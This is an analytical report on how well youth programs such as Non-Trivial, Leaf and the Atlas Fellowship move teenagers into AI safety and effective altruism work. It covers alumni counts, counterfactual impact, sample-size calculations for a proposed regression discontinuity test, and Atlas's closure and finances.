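By autumn 2026, the staff of Non-Trivial and Leaf had traced more than 500 recent graduates of their programs. Atlas closed 17 months after its first fellows arrived in Berkeley. The public evidence about Atlas fellows comes mostly from a few individuals.

### The graduates Non-Trivial and Leaf have traced

More than 40 former students have held a named position with an organisation in effective altruism or AI safety. These organisations include Redwood Research, which does technical AI safety research; SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics; and the campaign group PauseAI. Other former students have helped run effective altruism groups at Oxford, Berkeley and other universities. The count also includes places on training programs like MATS, where newcomers to AI safety do research under a mentor.

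More than half of the former students who named their university were at an Ivy League school or one of the global top ten. Former students have also published dozens of papers, won medals at science and mathematics olympiads, and founded nonprofits that work in several countries. At least one wrote AI legislation that became state law.

These are impressive achievements for people mostly around 20, but it is hard to say how typical they are. If all 40 or so are among the 500, they make up about 8% of the group. But at least 1,700 students finished a selective course at Non-Trivial or Leaf in 2023, 2024 and 2026 alone. If the staff know of only 40 such people among all their graduates, the share is closer to 2%. Many of the 2026 graduates are still at school, though, so the most useful figure is probably between the two.

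The count of 40 also gives equal weight to a student who organizes a weekly discussion group at Warwick and someone with a full-time job at Redwood Research. A breakdown by type of position and by the year each student took the course would make the count much easier to interpret.

### Atlas fellows

Two of the three fellows whom 34th Street Magazine interviewed now work on AI safety. Jason, the fellow from Singapore, later helped write the proposal for verifying AI systems. Atlas Fellowship quoted Samuel Cottrell, who took part in a trial run of the summer program, as saying the ten days had "changed my life's trajectory more than any other". Jamie Kim, a 2022 fellow, said the program had opened paths to "the impact that I've always wanted to make".

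Testimonials like Kim's are hard to use as evidence of a program's effect, because someone who has always wanted to make an impact might have found another way to do it.

Atlas made broader claims in its tax return for 2023, which Intellispect reproduces. It listed better analytical abilities and more confidence "in generating worldwide impact" among its main results, but gave no measurements. In early 2023, a fellow who had worked at two of the summer sessions thought nobody could properly judge Atlas for another five to ten years, which would be 2028 at the earliest.

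### Why good outcomes don't prove a good program

Suppose eight students who took a course later work on AI safety. If five would have done so anyway, the course added three people to the field, and if all eight would have, it added none. A list of alumni shows how many work on AI safety, but not how many would have done so without the course.

The second number is probably fairly high, because Non-Trivial and Leaf pick exceptional students who have chosen to spend their free time on the world's problems. Such students often do well and often go into work that helps others, whether or not they took a course at 16.

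The university figure says even less about the programs' effect. A group with an average SAT score near Harvard's will send many of its members to places like Harvard. If anything, the figure suggests that many of them would have met these ideas soon anyway, because Oxford, Berkeley and other top universities have effective altruism groups or AI safety clubs that recruit new students. For some students, then, the programs may have brought an interest forward by two or three years instead of creating it. (Those years could still be valuable, particularly if there is little time left to make advanced AI safe.)

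Students who report their university may also differ from those who don't, since people tend to share good news more readily. In a made-up example, 300 of 1,000 graduates are at top universities. If 80% of those 300 report where they are, but only 35% of the other 700 do, the staff will hear from 240 people at top universities and 245 at others. About half the answers will come from top universities, although the true share is 30%.

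Several programs can also take credit for the same person. Harris concluded in Leaf's review of its pilots that some of the most promising students at the 2023 residential had already taken Leaf's online courses or done Non-Trivial's fellowship, and had gained about as much from those as from the residential. If one of these students now works in biosecurity, each program can count the student as a graduate, but they can't all be fully responsible for the student's career.

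MATS has a limited number of places, so a Non-Trivial graduate who wins one takes it from another applicant. The world gains only the difference between what the two would contribute, which could be large or almost nothing.

Staff at both programs know about the problem and have tried to measure their influence more directly. *Leaf's Winter 2026 Cohort* uses the term "counterfactual finds" for the 20 Leaf graduates whom Non-Trivial accepted although they had never applied there. Leaf clearly got them into that year's Research Foundations course, but some might have applied a year later, and it is too soon to know whether the second course will change what they do.

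What students do after a course is better evidence than their ratings of it. After the early 2024 courses, 68% of the main group on Leaf's AI course signed up for a further program, and 32% of the main group on its history course proposed their own projects. But signing up is easy, and the keenest students would be the most likely to do it anyway.

Costafreda-Fu, from the team that won Non-Trivial's 2023 competition, credited the fellowship with several changes and later began working on AI information security governance. That looks like the result Non-Trivial wants, and the fellowship probably helped. But Costafreda-Fu was already interested in cybersecurity, so even a detailed personal account may not show what would have happened without the fellowship.

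### Leaf's comparison with rejected applicants

After the 2023 residential, Harris and Noetel compared accepted applicants with those who had been narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between the groups. This comparison came closest to a proper test. Harris found the results disappointing, but Leaf's review does not give the size of any effect.

The study was probably too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. Only 54 accepted students had filled in Leaf's consent form, so each group probably had at most about 50 people. If 5% of the rejected applicants planned a career in AI safety, for example, the share among accepted students would have to be about 24% for the study to have a good chance of finding the difference.

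Differences in averages are easier to detect than differences in rare outcomes. On a ten-point question where answers typically fall about two points from the average, comparing groups of 50 could reliably detect a difference of a little over one point. So the study could have missed a modest change in attitudes, but would probably have found a dramatic one. The result doesn't show that residentials have no effect, but Harris was right to act on it, because a residential needs a large effect to justify its cost.

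Three months is also a short time. A student might come home enthusiastic and forget most of the program by the next summer, or barely change at first and then remember one conversation when choosing a degree.

Much longer comparisons are possible. In *Social Mobility Foundation Aspiring Professionals Programme*, the British government's Employment Data Lab evaluated a program for 16- to 18-year-olds. It followed 4,354 participants through official records for seven years and compared them with similar young people who had not taken part. It estimated that the program raised the share who earned a degree from the Russell Group, a set of leading British research universities, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

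This method has a big advantage over a survey, because the records include participants who dislike filling in forms. Its weakness is that official records don't measure ambition, and of two people with the same grades and background, the more ambitious one is more likely to join a program. Leaf could in principle use similar records for its earlier students, who were all based in the UK. But the records would show where they studied more reliably than whether they worked on AI safety, because most employers' entries would not distinguish an AI safety researcher from any other programmer.

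### A test that would work

Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would help account for differences in ambition. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Suppose Leaf scores its applicants out of 100 and accepts everyone with 80 or more. A student who scored 81 and one who scored 79 are nearly the same, since one puzzle or a bad night's sleep may explain the gap, and both wanted to take the course. If many more of the students just above 80 are working on global risks five years later, the course is the most likely reason.

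To run the test, staff would do the following:

1. Score every applicant and fix the cut-off before making any offers.
2. Record everyone within a few points of it, on both sides.
3. Look up both groups after three and five years in the same way, preferably from public profiles rather than a survey.
4. Compare the share of each group working in the field.

Comparing accepted students with rejected ones requires a lot of students because few people in either group will enter the field. If the true rates were 10% for accepted students and 5% for rejected ones, we would expect ten people and five in groups of 100. By chance we might easily see eight and seven, which would be weak evidence of a difference.

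The usual formula for the number of students needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For rates of 10% and 5%, the part in square brackets is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.1375. Dividing by 0.05² (0.0025) gives 55, and multiplying that by 2.8² (7.84) gives 431. So the test needs about 430 students in each group, or 860 in all.

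The number changes quickly with the size of the effect:

| Rate among accepted students | Rate among rejected students | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | About 70 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| 8% | 5% | About 1,050 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |

Atlas taught 194 students in two years, and few of them can have been borderline cases, so it could not have detected a difference such as 10% against 5% between borderline students it accepted and near misses it rejected. Non-Trivial and Leaf could detect a difference of that size, because they accepted about 1,450 students for Research Foundations and Leaf's courses in 2026. If the lowest-scoring 30% count as borderline, that is about 436 students, and thousands of rejected applicants could be compared with them. Tracing 430 near misses would take roughly as much work as tracing 500 graduates, which the staff have already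 done. Applicants would have to agree on the application form to be traced.

There are some practical problems:

- Leaf invites rejected applicants to take a course alone. A comparison would therefore measure the value of discussions, feedback and belonging to a group, and would understate the value of the whole course.
- A student whom one program rejects may join the other, as 23 did in 2026.
- If staff can find only 70% of the people they look for, they need to start with about 615 in each group.
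- Accepted students still score a little higher than rejected ones, and correcting for this can require two or three times as many people.

A lottery would avoid the last problem. Staff could accept the clearest cases as usual and draw lots for the remaining places among applicants they found hard to rank. This might also be fairer than treating an extra point on a puzzle test as meaningful.

Neither design would convince someone who thinks a few exceptional people do most of the good, because both measure the effect on borderline students, not the best ones. A course might do little for the typical student near the cut-off and still transform the top scorer's career. To test that, a program would have to turn away some of its best applicants at random, which staff would understandably hate to do. Still, most of the students Non-Trivial and Leaf hope to add would presumably come from near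 today's cut-off, so the results would be relevant to whether they should expand.

### Atlas's closing letter

Vollmer had much less evidence when he announced the closure in November 2023. His letter on Atlas Fellowship's website mentions long conversations with fellows and advisers and a "thorough evaluation of our program impacts", but gives no results from the evaluation. He attributed the decision to changes in funding, less success than he had hoped for, and rapid progress in AI.

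Vollmer wrote that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but that donors were now unlikely to fund this. This is plausible because, at Atlas's 2023 cost per student, even 200 students would have required about $10 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy had given Atlas in total. The FTX Future Fund, the other obvious funder, had shut down a year earlier.

This explains why Atlas couldn't grow, but not why it couldn't continue at the same size. Open Philanthropy had given it $2 million only seven months earlier, and *Atlas Fellowship*, Good Ventures' entry for the grant, still describes the work as developing "large-scale talent search and scholarship programs". Atlas did need new money to run for another year. According to Intellispect, it ended 2023 with net assets of about $800,000, less than a fifth of what it had spent that year. We don't know whether Vollmer asked for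 a smaller grant and was refused, or preferred to stop.

Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Non-Trivial in October 2023, a month before Atlas closed, so it was still willing to fund programs for teenagers. The problem with Atlas at that point was probably its high cost rather than its students' age.

Vollmer thought Atlas had helped exceptional young people start ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". This is the most informative part of the letter, because founders don't often admit such a thing in public. How bad the results were depends on how much he had hoped for. A program that costs more than $50,000 per student needs very good results, so he might have closed Atlas even if it was doing moderately well.

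He also had to judge quickly. The 2022 fellows had been home for a little over a year and the 2023 fellows for a few months, so he could have seen their projects and plans but hardly any careers. That was enough to show whether fellows were starting the kind of project Atlas wanted, but not whether a quiet student would become an important researcher at 30.

The last reason, Vollmer wrote, was that he and others on the staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves. Atlas reported 15 employees in 2023, according to Intellispect, though many were presumably part-time, since their pay totalled only about $600,000. The staff could take jobs in the field within months, while most of their students were years away from doing so. This kind of reasoning can lead the leaders of a small organisation to leave even when its program works.

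### Will today's teenagers be too late?

The same worry about arriving too late applies to the students, though the letter doesn't say so. A fellow who was 16 in the summer of 2022 is 20 in 2026, typically halfway through a degree. The fellow might graduate in 2028 and finish a doctorate in 2034, and by then companies and governments may already have made the most important decisions about advanced AI.

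How much this matters depends on how long newcomers can still make a difference. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that this period ends, either because the danger has passed or because a catastrophe has happened. The table shows the chance, seen from 2022, that the period would last until the fellow was ready to work.

| Chance of ending each year | Still open at 22, in 2028 | Still open at 28, in 2034 |
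|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 69% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 30% | 12% | 1% |

At 3% a year, the delay is a minor drawback, but at 30% a donor should strongly prefer people who are already 22. A recruit who can start now would then be worth about eight times as much as an equally good one who needs six more years, compared with about twice as much at 10%. An online course that costs a few hundred dollars per student may still be a good buy after that penalty, but spending $50,000 on each student would be much harder to justify.

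But some students don't wait six years to start. Graduates of Non-Trivial and Leaf already do research through MATS and similar programs in their late teens or soon afterwards. Jason helped write a proposal on AI verification as a teenager, and Costafreda-Fu was working on the security of AI models while still in high school. For someone who takes a course at 16 and starts work at 18, there is a 49% chance that the period is still open, even if it has a 30% chance of closing each year.

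This reply works for the students who manage it, who seem to be a small minority. It also depends on whether a 19-year-old's research is already useful or mainly good practice. As AI takes over more of the work, a young researcher with a good idea can get much further without a laboratory or a team. But people are increasingly left to choose problems and check results, and experience helps with both. It is hard to know which effect will be larger.

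Policy work and campaigning may have an effect sooner, because a student can draft a bill or organize a campaign without a doctorate, as the graduate whose AI legislation became law showed. The argument is also weaker for problems such as global poverty, although fast progress in AI could change those too.

The worry about time is more a reason to change these programs than to abandon them. It is a reason to favor 18-year-olds over 15-year-olds, and projects that lead straight into further work over general career advice. By that standard, Non-Trivial's mentored research stage is a good fit, and a scholarship meant to support someone through university is a poor one.

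### What happened to Atlas's staff and money

Vollmer moved into AI safety as chief operating officer of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. He also helped manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. By December 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer listed him on its team. Its chief of staff at that time was Nicole Sanna, who had built and run Atlas's operations systems.

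Atlas co-founder Sydney Von Arx left in December 2022, before the program closed. According to *METR's Sydney Von Arx*, she worked at METR, an AI testing organisation, on adversarial stress-testing, or deliberately trying to make safety measures fail. *MATS's Stream overview* lists her as a member of technical staff at Nightingale and a mentor for the winter 2026 cohort of MATS, one of the research training programs that Non-Trivial and Leaf graduates now join.

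Atlas continued to exist as a legal entity because it still had scholarships to pay. In 2024 its officers were Leopold Aschenbrenner as president, Ashley Lin as treasurer and Von Arx as secretary. All three were unpaid and worked about half an hour a week, according to Grantable.

Fellows have drawn much more of their award money since early 2023, when many had not drawn any. Atlas owed about $4.56 million in awards at the end of 2022 (Impala lists this figure under 2023), $3.15 million at the end of 2023 and $1.64 million at the end of 2024. It had recorded about $7.1 million in scholarships and other grants over its two active years, so it had settled roughly three-quarters of that amount by the end of 2024.

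The debt fell by about $1.5 million in 2024, which is the best available estimate of what fellows received that year, though some awards may have lapsed. The $688,100 that Impala lists beside its description of the payments is almost certainly what Atlas spent running the program. It matches Atlas's total program expenses minus a $10,000 grant to a Swiss nonprofit, and Atlas explained that paying old scholarships did not count as a new expense.

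The accounts don't show how fellows spent the money. At the end of 2024, Atlas had about $540,000 left after setting aside everything it still owed fellows.
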